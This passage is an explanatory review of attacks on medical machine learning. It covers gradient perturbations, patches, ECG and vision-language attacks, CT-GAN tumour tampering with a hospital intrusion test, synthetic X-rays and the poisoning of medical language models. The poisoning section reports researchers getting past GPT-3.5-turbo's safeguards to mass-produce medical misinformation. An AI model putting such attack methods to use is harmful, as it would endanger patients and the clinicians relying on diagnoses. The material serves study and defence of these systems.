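# Adversarial attacks and unintended consequences in medical machine learning, and the case for testing chosen failures

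## Medical prediction systems and how they are usually scored

A medical prediction system is a computer program that uses patterns in earlier patients' records to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung or how likely the patient is to die in hospital. Most of these systems now use machine learning. Developers give a program many past cases with the right answers, rather than writing rules by hand, and the program adjusts itself until its answers come close to the right ones. The developers then report how often the program is right on cases it was not trained on, and that number is usually the main evidence that the system works.

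Researchers have given two reasons why this evidence is not enough. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, JAMA, 2017) argued that an accurate model can still lead to harm through the way physicians use it, and that hospitals should want proof of better patient outcomes as well as good scores. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) showed that changes to images too slight for a person to notice could make three accurate image models fail. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers, Ito and colleagues, Science, 2019) repeated the warning and proposed that regulators assess how well a device resists such attacks.

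One response is to test for failure directly. A tester picks a failure in advance, such as the model missing a melanoma after a small change to the photograph, and tries to cause it. "Deliberate failure modes" are failures that a tester chooses and provokes in this way. "Deliberate" refers to the tester's intent, since outside the test the same failure might result from an attack, an accident or careless use.

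### Four kinds of system

Image classifiers take a picture and return a probability that it shows a given disease. LumineticsCore checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye, and gives its result without a doctor's reading. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first authorized it in April 2018, under the name IDx-DR. By June 2026 the agency had authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), puts the September list at 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology. A product on the list may have few users. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17%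 of physicians reported working with AI that assists diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

Risk scores use data from the electronic health record, the hospital's running file on each patient. Epic, a large American vendor of record systems, supplies a Deterioration Index that uses vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' observations to estimate how likely an inpatient is to get suddenly worse. Hospitals have used such software for decades. In a 2024 national survey, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive models that ran inside their record system, up from 66% a year earlier. About nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict how inpatients' health would change.

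An American insurer pays a hospital according to codes that record each diagnosis and procedure, and it can refuse a claim it finds unjustified. A typical billing and claims model estimates, before the hospital sends a claim, whether the insurer will refuse it. Other models propose the codes or draft appeals. The trade publication HIT Consultant (2026) reports that 37% of health systems use generative AI (models that produce text or images) in billing and collection, and that 45% use AI to work on denied claims. Billing was also the fastest-growing use of predictive models in hospitals. Among hospitals that had such models, 36% used them for billing in 2023 and 61% did in 2024. The FDA's count doesn't include any of these billing and claims models, because US law excludes administrative support software from its definition of a medical device.

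Large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text to read and write language, are the newest of these systems. Patients can use them directly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a service that lets US users connect their medical records to the chatbot and ask about them. In a poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026), 29% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. OpenAI sells a separate product for clinicians, and *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* (November 2026) introduced agents for it, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other healthcare software.

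In an American Medical Association survey, 72% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose, most commonly to summarize research and standards of care (39%). The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who are unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Hospitals have adopted AI somewhat more slowly. In 2024, 31.5% had generative AI in their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device built on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service, so language models have reached patients and clinicians without the agency's authorization as devices.

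### How a model learns from labelled cases

Finlayson and colleagues followed the usual procedure in building three classifiers, which they then attacked. They built one to detect diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, one for pneumothorax (air in the chest that makes a lung collapse) in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of the skin. All the images were labeled and came from public collections. The retinal images were originally graded by severity, and the researchers converted the grades to yes or no, counting grade 2 or worse as disease that a specialist should see.

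A model of this type is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pixel values go in at one end and a probability comes out at the other. Training needs a measure of how wrong that probability is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave the correct label 90%, the loss is about 0.11; if it gave it 10%, the loss is about 2.30. The training program works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it:

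new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the loss

Training repeats this over many batches of images. Finlayson and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Like most developers of medical image models, they started with a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs (ResNet-50, trained on the ImageNet collection) and continued its training on medical images, including rotated and mirrored versions to add variety.

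A model with millions of parameters can nearly memorize its training cases, so its success on those cases proves little. Developers therefore keep some cases out of training and score the model only on these held-out cases. Finlayson and colleagues held out about 12% of the retinal data and 15% of the other two sets. They split the retinal images and chest X-rays by patient, so that no patient had images in both the training and held-out data. Such images are often distinctive enough to identify a patient, so a model trained on one X-ray of a patient might get the next one right by recognizing the person rather than the disease.

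The held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases. A good score on them is evidence that the system will work on similar patients, with labels from the same source. It doesn't establish how well the system would work on other patients or with labels from elsewhere.

### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The model flags some patients as sick and clears the rest.

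| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients that it classifies correctly, 890 (80 plus 810) of 1,000, or 89%.

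Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to understand, but also the most likely to mislead. A program that automatically cleared every patient would score 90% on the same group, one point better than the model, while missing every case of the disease. This problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. A flagged patient is also less likely to be sick when the disease is rare. In the table, 80 of the 170 flagged patients are sick, a little under half. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 107 people, of whom 8 would be sick.

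Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which patients are flagged. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, lets people compare models without choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. The 1,000 patients, 100 sick and 900 healthy, make 90,000 such pairs. If there are no ties, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the sick patient has the higher score in 81,000 of them. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value of 0 would mean that every sick patient scored below every healthy one, which is very unlikely to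 happen by accident.

On unaltered held-out images, the retina model of Finlayson and colleagues had an accuracy of 91.0% and an AUROC of 0.910. The figures were 94.9% and 0.937 for the chest X-rays, and 87.6% and 0.858 for the skin photographs. Accuracy can stay high even when AUROC drops sharply, as happened in one of their control experiments. When they pasted a patch made from another X-ray onto each chest image, accuracy fell only to 92.1%, but AUROC fell to 0.539, close to guessing. This is probably because most of the X-rays showed no pneumothorax, so a model that could barely tell sick from healthy could still be right most of the time by predicting no pneumothorax for nearly every image.

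Evaluating language models takes an extra step because they can produce a paragraph of advice instead of a flag or a score. Evaluators commonly either ask questions with known answers and measure accuracy, the share the model gets right, or have physicians grade the replies.

### Three sources of failure

A model that scores well can contribute to harm because someone makes it fail on purpose, because it makes mistakes in ordinary use, or because people use its correct predictions badly.

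Finlayson and colleagues studied deliberate interference, in which a person with something to gain alters a model's input to change its output.

Ordinary errors can occur without an attacker. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022), a chapter for the US National Academy of Medicine, cites a finding that the hour of a laboratory test can predict a patient's outcome better than the result does, because a test at two in the morning usually means an emergency. A model that relies on the hour may do well at the hospital that supplied its data and badly at one with other routines. Researchers call such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on dataset shift. A model can also do acceptably on average but poorly on a subgroup of patients for whom it had too little data.

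Misuse of a correct model is harder to spot because checking its predictions reveals no errors. Chen and colleagues mention that a model may learn to associate a chaplain's visit with a higher risk of death. The prediction is sound, since chaplains visit the dying, but cancelling the visits to lower the risk would not prevent any deaths. The mistake is obvious here, but a physician could easily make it with a drug or a test by assuming that something that predicts an outcome also changes it.

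The causes can combine, as when a clinician accepts a wrong reading that a second look would have caught. Distinguishing them is still useful because they have different remedies. Securing the images does not make up for having too little data on a subgroup, and collecting more data does not correct a physician's misunderstanding of what a score is for. A held-out test mainly measures ordinary errors, since it includes no attacker and usually no physician.

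### Threat models, white-box and black-box attacks

How much an attack matters depends on who could carry it out. Security researchers use a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they can access and what they want. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a dermatologist who earns money from unnecessary operations, and an insurer that pays only if a classifier confirms the need for surgery. The dermatologist wants a reading that justifies the operation, and can alter the photograph before sending it but cannot access the insurer's computers. Another of their imagined attackers, an ophthalmologist, sticks a patterned patch on the camera lens, so a defence that protects image files would stop the dermatologist but not this attack.

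Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's inner workings, above all its parameters. The attacker can then repeat the slope calculation from training, but hold the parameters fixed and work out how to change each pixel to increase the loss.

A black-box attack doesn't need that access. Finlayson and colleagues trained a second model independently, made altered images that fooled it, and then gave those images to the original. This can work because models trained for the same task often share weaknesses. However, their second model had the same architecture (arrangement of calculations) as the original, and the attack would be harder for an outsider who didn't know the architecture. In medicine, the architecture may not be hard to guess. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all of the most successful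 published image models started from one of a small set of networks already trained on ImageNet, and they expected developers to keep publishing their architectures for transparency.

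## Altering an image so that a model or a radiologist misreads it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. This change, called a perturbation, can be too small for a person to see. A white-box attacker, who has access to the model's parameters, finds a perturbation by calculating gradients as in training, but uses them to adjust the image instead of the parameters.

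### The gradient attack, step by step

An attacker starts with a close-up photograph of a harmless mole that a model correctly classifies as benign. The model receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel in a 224 by 224 image. The attacker runs the photograph through the model and computes the loss for the correct label, which is low because the model is right. The attacker then computes how fast the loss would rise or fall if any one of these numbers increased slightly. These rates make up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

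Next the attacker picks a limit, written ε (epsilon), on how far any one number may move from its original value. If the slopes held exactly over that distance, the most damaging change would be to move every number by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. Doing this once is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

altered image = original image + ε × sign of the slope of the loss

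In a real network the slopes shift as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇L(xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and α is the step size. After every step, the projection Π takes any number that differs from its original value by more than ε and resets it to the nearest permitted value.

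PGD's extra steps can make it much more damaging than FGSM. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked a skin model that was right on 87.6% of unaltered images. They set ε to 1/255, so each pixel value could change by at most 1/255 of the range from black to white. FGSM reduced accuracy to 30.0%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 0.4%.

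### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score s, and turns the score into a probability of malignancy, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The weights average 0.001 in size, ignoring their signs. The harmless mole gets a score of −2, or a probability of 12%.

For a benign image, the slope of this model's loss for each number is the probability of malignancy times that number's weight. The sign of the slope is therefore just the sign of the weight. With ε at 0.02, the attacker adds 0.02 to every number with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every number with a negative one. On average each change moves the score by 0.00002, but they all push in the same direction:

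0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3.0

The score rises from −2 to +1 and the probability of malignancy from 12% to 73%. The loss goes from 0.13 to 1.3.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each number goes up or down by 0.02. The changes are as large as before, but their effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the score typically moves by 0.00002 times the square root of 150,528, or about 0.008, and the probability of malignancy changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The chosen perturbation is about 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size, so a model that handles such noise well may still have no resistance to an attack.

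Finlayson and colleagues write that adversarial examples are usually attributed to the many parts of real networks that are linear over short distances, even though the networks as a whole are not linear. They add that overfitting and stopping training too early do not cause these examples, so more careful ordinary training would not remove them.

### The 2018 experiment on three medical models

Finlayson and colleagues attacked their retina, chest X-ray and skin models with 20 steps of PGD, limiting the change to each pixel to an ε of 0.02. They did not state the pixel scale. The limit equals about five of the 255 steps between black and white if the scale ran from 0 to 1, or about half that if it ran from −1 to 1. They judged the changes invisible to people. The table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets.

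| Images given to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) | 0.00% (0.000) |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
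| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

The white-box attack made all three models misclassify every image. Their AUROC was 0 because the attack lowered sick patients' scores and raised healthy patients' scores. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images, so a hospital couldn't have caught the attack by looking for low-confidence predictions.

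The black-box attack, built using the second model, worked almost as well against the retina model. The skin model still got 37.9% of images right, but its AUROC of 0.071 means it ranked almost all pairs of patients in the wrong order.

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the picture. The attacker tries the patch in many positions and at many angles, adjusting its pixels to raise the model's average probability for a chosen label over the whole training set. PGD needs the digital file of each image it alters, but a finished patch works on any image, so the ophthalmologist in Finlayson's scenario could stick one on the camera lens.

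A patch might do damage merely by hiding part of the picture or by containing what looks like diseased tissue. As a control, the researchers cut natural patches from the real images that the model had scored most strongly for the target label, and pasted them on at the same size. These patches lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points and harmed AUROC more, so some of the damage comes from pasting on any patch, but most of the collapse in accuracy came from the optimized pattern.

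Zero percent accuracy is a worst case, because the attackers altered every image in the test set and knew the correct label of each. A real attacker would probably alter only a few images, and a model's accuracy over a whole year might hardly change. The three models were also the researchers' own rather than commercial products, although they used the same kind of network as leading published systems of the time.

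### Why an attack on one model works on another

A perturbation made on one model can also cause errors in another, which researchers call transfer. This happens partly because medical developers start from the same few pretrained networks. In an experiment on five collections of small medical images, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that the images also contribute (*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*).

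They first trained a model in the ordinary way. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked a label at random, perturbed the image until the model gave that label, and saved the image under the new label. To a specialist, these would look like ordinary medical images with the wrong labels. They then trained a new model on only these images and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

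A model trained on random labels should do no better than guessing. The new model's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across classes) was 59.2% on tissue slides with nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. It could only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also accompany the diagnosis in real images. Mouton and colleagues call these patterns nonrobust features. They help a model predict the diagnosis but mean nothing to people, and a tiny change to the image is enough to switch them from one class to another. Two models trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that switches those features will then mislead both.

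How well attacks transfer between architectures is less clear. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tried seven attack methods on seven architectures and four sets of medical images. They defined the attack success rate as the share of images that the model got wrong after the change. Attacks made on one model succeeded on others about 81% of the time, and an attack that combined several models succeeded 92.3% of the time. Both figures are probably too high. The researchers used networks pretrained on everyday photographs and never trained them on the medical images, so the networks would have got many images wrong without any attack. The combined attack also drew on every model in the target's family, apparently including the target itself. The differences between targets may be more informative. Among the older convolutional networks, ResNet-50 was the hardest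 to fool with attacks made on other models (72% to 74%) and Inception-v3 the easiest (81% to 82%).

### Attacks on heart tracings

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Plain PGD suits it poorly because each step moves every point on the line up or down by the same amount, which leaves square-edged jumps that no heart produces. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) avoided these jumps by averaging the perturbation over neighbouring points before adding it to the tracing. They ran PGD on the unsmoothed perturbation but computed the loss from the smoothed one, which limited the search to smooth changes.

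The attacked network used the design that won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms, and it read 88% of test recordings correctly. The smooth attack changed its diagnosis on 74% of the recordings it had read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered tracings with the originals and judged, on average, that the two tracings belonged to the same diagnostic class in 246.5 of the pairs.

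The specialists also tried to pick out the altered tracing in each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They succeeded 95% of the time when the attack was plain PGD and 62% when it was the smooth attack. Whether people notice an attack therefore depends partly on how much the attacker knows about what a normal recording looks like.

*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar test, in which three cardiologists read every altered tracing the same way as the original. Cardiologists read rhythm from the distance between peaks, and most of the changes fell in the valleys, where the three mistook them for instrument noise.

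Adversarial examples can be plentiful and can survive some interference. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of an altered tracing by adding random noise and smoothing it again, and the network misread all of them. They could also join the left half of one altered tracing to the right half of another, and the network would still misread the result. The misread tracings formed a wide band around the original line.

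### Attacks on models that read images and write text

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input, and it can describe a scan in a paragraph. An attacker usually cannot see inside the commercial ones. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (*When Background Matters*, 2026) built their attack on four public models from the CLIP family, which match pictures to captions, and then tested the altered images on six vision-language models.

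The researchers had a language model write a false but plausible diagnosis for each image, then built a target picture from that text. A segmentation program outlined the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, which the attack left unchanged. The attack adjusted pixels in ten squares of background over 300 small steps, moving the CLIP models' numerical description of the scan towards that of the target. An extra term in the loss rewarded changes that drew the model's attention away from the diseased area. Unlike attacks that place written instructions in a picture, this one added no readable message to the scan.

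A language model graded how far each answer had shifted towards a wrong but believable diagnosis. The average grades were 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two general models with public parameters, and 0.68 for the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. These grades do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed. In one example, the report changed from a possible brain tumour to a normal scan.

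Models that reason at length before answering resisted the attacks better. In the tests of individual components, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.46 and 0.48 and the medical model MedVLM-R1 scored 0.39. It isn't clear that the reasoning itself protects them, because the models differ in other ways. Newer versions have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the other commercial model in the test.

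The attack also needed larger changes to the image than attacks on plain classifiers do. Cutting the limit on those changes from 16/255 to 4/255 lowered the grade on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.74 to 0.43. Removing the term that shifts attention instead lowered it to 0.55. Standard defences that add noise to the image or clean it up before the model processes it also weakened the attack, lowering the grade to about 0.51 on a Qwen model, but did not stop it.

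### Adversarial training and its price

The most direct defence is adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the developer runs an attack on the current model and then trains the model to give the right answer on the altered images as well. As the model changes, the developer makes new attacks against it. Mouton and colleagues used a version that adds two terms together:

loss = error on the original image + β × difference between the model's answers to the original and altered images

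A larger β makes the model more robust to attack but puts less weight on classifying the original image correctly. They set β to 5, used ten steps of PGD with an ε of 4/255, and tested the finished models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

Their ordinary models were right at most 0.04% of the time under attack, while the adversarially trained ones were right 57% to 74% of the time, depending on the collection. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 percentage points. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on a set of retinal scans. The loss fits their other experiment, since nonrobust features help a model predict and adversarial training teaches it to ignore them.

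Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common attacks are. On the tissue-slide figures, if an ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong and the robust model gets between 57% and 74% of them right, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter at least 14% to 18% of all images. A hospital is unlikely to face anywhere near that many attacks. It might still prefer the robust model, because an attacker chooses which cases the model gets wrong, while ordinary errors are not deliberate. Finlayson and colleagues describe the trade as an ethical problem, since defending against attackers can mean worse diagnoses for patients whom nobody is attacking.

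The calculation leaves out that adversarial training can also improve accuracy on poor-quality images. Mouton and colleagues tested their models on images with blur, noise, altered contrast or heavy compression, as might come from a poor scanner or a careless export. On corrupted tissue slides, the ordinary model's accuracy was 24.9% and the robust model's was 45.8%. On corrupted retinal scans, the ordinary model reached 27.7% and the robust model 60.9%. The robust models did better on four of the five collections, so a hospital that expects images of uneven quality might want adversarial training even if it isn't worried about attackers. However, the images measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers did not try including blurred and noisy images in ordinary training, which would take less computation.

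Adversarial training can work better when the task is narrow and the attack can change the image only slightly. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studies a program that stands in for a human reader when engineers choose CT scanner settings. After adversarial training, gradient attacks with an ε of up to about 0.01 almost never succeeded. Training against attacks on the program's classifications also made it better at locating findings under attack.

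Adversarial training protects a model against the kinds and sizes of change that the developer trained it on. Han and colleagues object that it cannot protect against methods nobody has invented yet, and they prefer mathematical proofs that no perturbation below a given size can change a model's answer. In 2018 such proofs existed only for small datasets or for models that were not accurate enough.

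### Detecting altered images

A hospital could also keep its accurate model and screen the images for tampering. Ma and colleagues found this surprisingly easy. They trained a simple classifier to tell attacked images from unaltered ones, using the numbers that a medical model computes in its second-to-last layer. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for all four attacks and all three kinds of image in the study. A detector trained only on FGSM also recognized the other attacks. With everyday photographs, comparable detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks.

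The same study found medical models easier to attack than models of everyday photographs, and this may be linked to its finding that the attacks are easy to detect. Ma and colleagues argue that networks designed to recognize a thousand kinds of everyday object are too complex for a question such as whether a mole is malignant. The loss around a medical image is then very steep, so a small change to the image is enough to cause a misreading. But the patterns the network learns from medical images are simple and usually cover a small area. A perturbation stands out because it spreads activity over regions unrelated to the disease.

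The detectors were tested only against standard attacks, which were not designed to evade them. A detector is also a model, so an attacker who knows about it can include its output in the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both the detector and the original model. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis that quickly broke a series of promising defences, all of which relied on hiding the model's gradients. Ma and colleagues expect attacks confined to the diseased area to be harder to detect.

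False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose someone has altered one image in 10,000, and a detector catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Staff would have to check about 100 unaltered images for each altered one.

In 2026, as in 2018, an image classifier with ordinary training has almost no resistance to a white-box attack. Adversarial training gives partial protection but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The best evidence for that protection comes from small images and limited perturbations. Detection works well against attackers who don't expect it.

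### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

The attacks described so far don't change the visible evidence of disease, so a radiologist would still read the image correctly. An attacker can also change that evidence. Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds lung tumours to CT scans or removes them (*CT-GAN*, 2019). It uses generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images, a second is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other.

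The software cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and has a neural network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. To add tumours, the researchers trained a network on 169 real nodules between 10 and 16 millimetres across, which they flipped, shifted and rotated to make 11,323 examples. To remove tumours, they trained a second network on harmless nodules less than 3 millimetres across, so that it would replace the tumour with one of these. The software then adds noise that matches the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. The result needs no manual retouching, so malware on a hospital's network could run the whole process.

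Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience each read 80 scans without knowing that some were altered. Thirty scans had tumours added, 30 had tumours removed, and 20 were genuine. The radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and agreed that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or biopsy. They found no cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of scans with tumours removed, though the paper's summary figure for removal is 95.8%. A lung cancer model that won a major competition in 2017 did about as badly. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missed it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

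The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Adding tumours still deceived them 70% of the time, and removing tumours 90% of the time. The radiologists also suspected genuine scans, so a warning alone would leave doctors unsure which scans to believe.

Pasting images of real tumours into scans was much less effective than using the GAN. In a control test, the researchers pasted tumours into ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fakes, but also mistook three of ten authentic scans for fakes. Pasting leaves cut airways and mismatched noise at the edges, which the GAN avoids by matching its changes to the surrounding tissue.

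The researchers tested a hospital's defences, with its permission, to find out whether an outsider could reach the scans. They waited until cleaners opened the doors at night, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner and the hospital network. Because the hospital did not encrypt its scans, they could then intercept them from a waiting room about 20 metres away. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice. Some hospitals may have improved since then, in 2019.

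### X-rays that never came from a patient

Mirsky and colleagues had to train their own networks, but today anyone can ask a commercial image generator for an X-ray. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Some of the fakes came from ChatGPT and showed various parts of the body. The rest were chest X-rays from RoentGen, a research model.

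The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images without knowing the purpose of the study. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience. Four multimodal language models scored between 57% and 85% on the same task, and GPT-4o, which had made the images, did not identify all of them.

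According to Tordjman, the fakes often look "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. These clues may disappear as generators improve. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists judged polyp images from two kinds of generator. They recognized every image from an older GAN as synthetic, but correctly classified images from a diffusion model, the newer technique, only 22.7% of the time. The study used just four images of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

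Fakes are harder to spot when the generator starts from a real X-ray. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two newer commercial generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, to make chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs or pneumonia. In half the cases, the generator received only a written description based on a real radiology report. In the other half, it also received a normal X-ray from someone of the same sex and similar age, to which it added the disease.

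Four radiologists with between 4 and 20 years of experience judged each image on its own. They knew they were looking for fakes, but not how many there were. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray (30.2% for gpt-image-2). Overall they caught 45.0% of the fakes and accepted 92.4% of the real images, so their main error was accepting fakes. They did better when they saw a fake they had missed next to a real X-ray of the same disease, but a radiologist would rarely have such a pair in practice.

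Adversarial training does not help against these images. A model that reports a tumour in a scan with an added tumour has described the picture correctly, so the defence has to verify where the picture came from. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend that the scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, a code computed from the image with a secret key. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the code no longer matches. The standard file format for medical images already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital use them. In 2026, Tordjman and colleagues still recommended signing images at capture, along with adding invisible watermarks. A signature does not protect against changes made before capture, such as a patch on the lens, and it works only if the viewing software checks it.

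## Planting false medical knowledge during training

An attacker who wants a medical AI system to give bad advice can corrupt the model before it receives any patient's data. One method is data poisoning, which means placing false or manipulated material in the data a model learns from. Large language models are an obvious target because much of their training text comes from web pages that anyone can write. An attacker can publish false pages for a model to learn from, add false examples to its later training, or directly edit the parameters of a finished model.

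### How false text becomes a false answer

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, so that it follows instructions or suits a particular job. The loss is the same as for an image classifier, except that the "correct label" is whatever token comes next in the text, whether or not the text is true.

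Suppose the training text contains 100 pages that name the usual treatment for a rare condition, with 90 naming drug A and 10 naming drug B. A model that learned only from these pages would minimize its average loss by giving drug A a probability of 90% and drug B 10%. If an attacker adds 90 pages that name drug B, the loss-minimizing probability for drug B rises to 100/190, or 53%. If a million pages discussed the condition, the same 90 pages would make almost no difference. Real models also learn from related text, so the proportions don't carry over exactly, but the example shows why an attack on a narrow subject may need only a tiny share of all the data.

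### False articles in The Pile

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text. They first sorted its parts by whether a stranger could get false text into them, classing research papers from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, as stable and web crawls, video subtitles and discussion sites as vulnerable. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, a copy of open web pages.

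The attacker only needs to be able to publish web pages and doesn't need access to the model or its developer. NYU Langone, the hospital where the study's senior researcher works, describes how an attacker could hide the false text in a page's invisible code and post the page in time for a scheduled crawl.

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to write false articles and bypassed its safeguards with little effort. Generating 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens cost less than $100, according to the paper's supplement. The articles covered chosen terms in general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, and contradicted accepted practice, for instance by playing down the risks of an operation. A separate experiment covered only vaccines.

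The researchers then trained their own models from scratch. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, they drew 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens from the false articles. They tried much smaller amounts on a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens. The smallest amount that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%, or one million tokens of vaccine misinformation. According to the paper's figures, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this attack used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate, and raised harmful content by 4.8%. The $5 does not include the cost of getting the articles onto web pages that a developer would use.

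To measure harm, the researchers gave each model short openings, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks", and let it continue. Reviewers judged hundreds of passages from clean and poisoned models without knowing which model had produced them. A 4.8% increase in harmful passages is too small for one user to notice, but it would affect everyone who asked the model about vaccines.

### Whether planted pages survive cleaning and fine-tuning

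Alber and colleagues put the false text directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get it past the developer's filters, and the developer's later fine-tuning might undo the damage.

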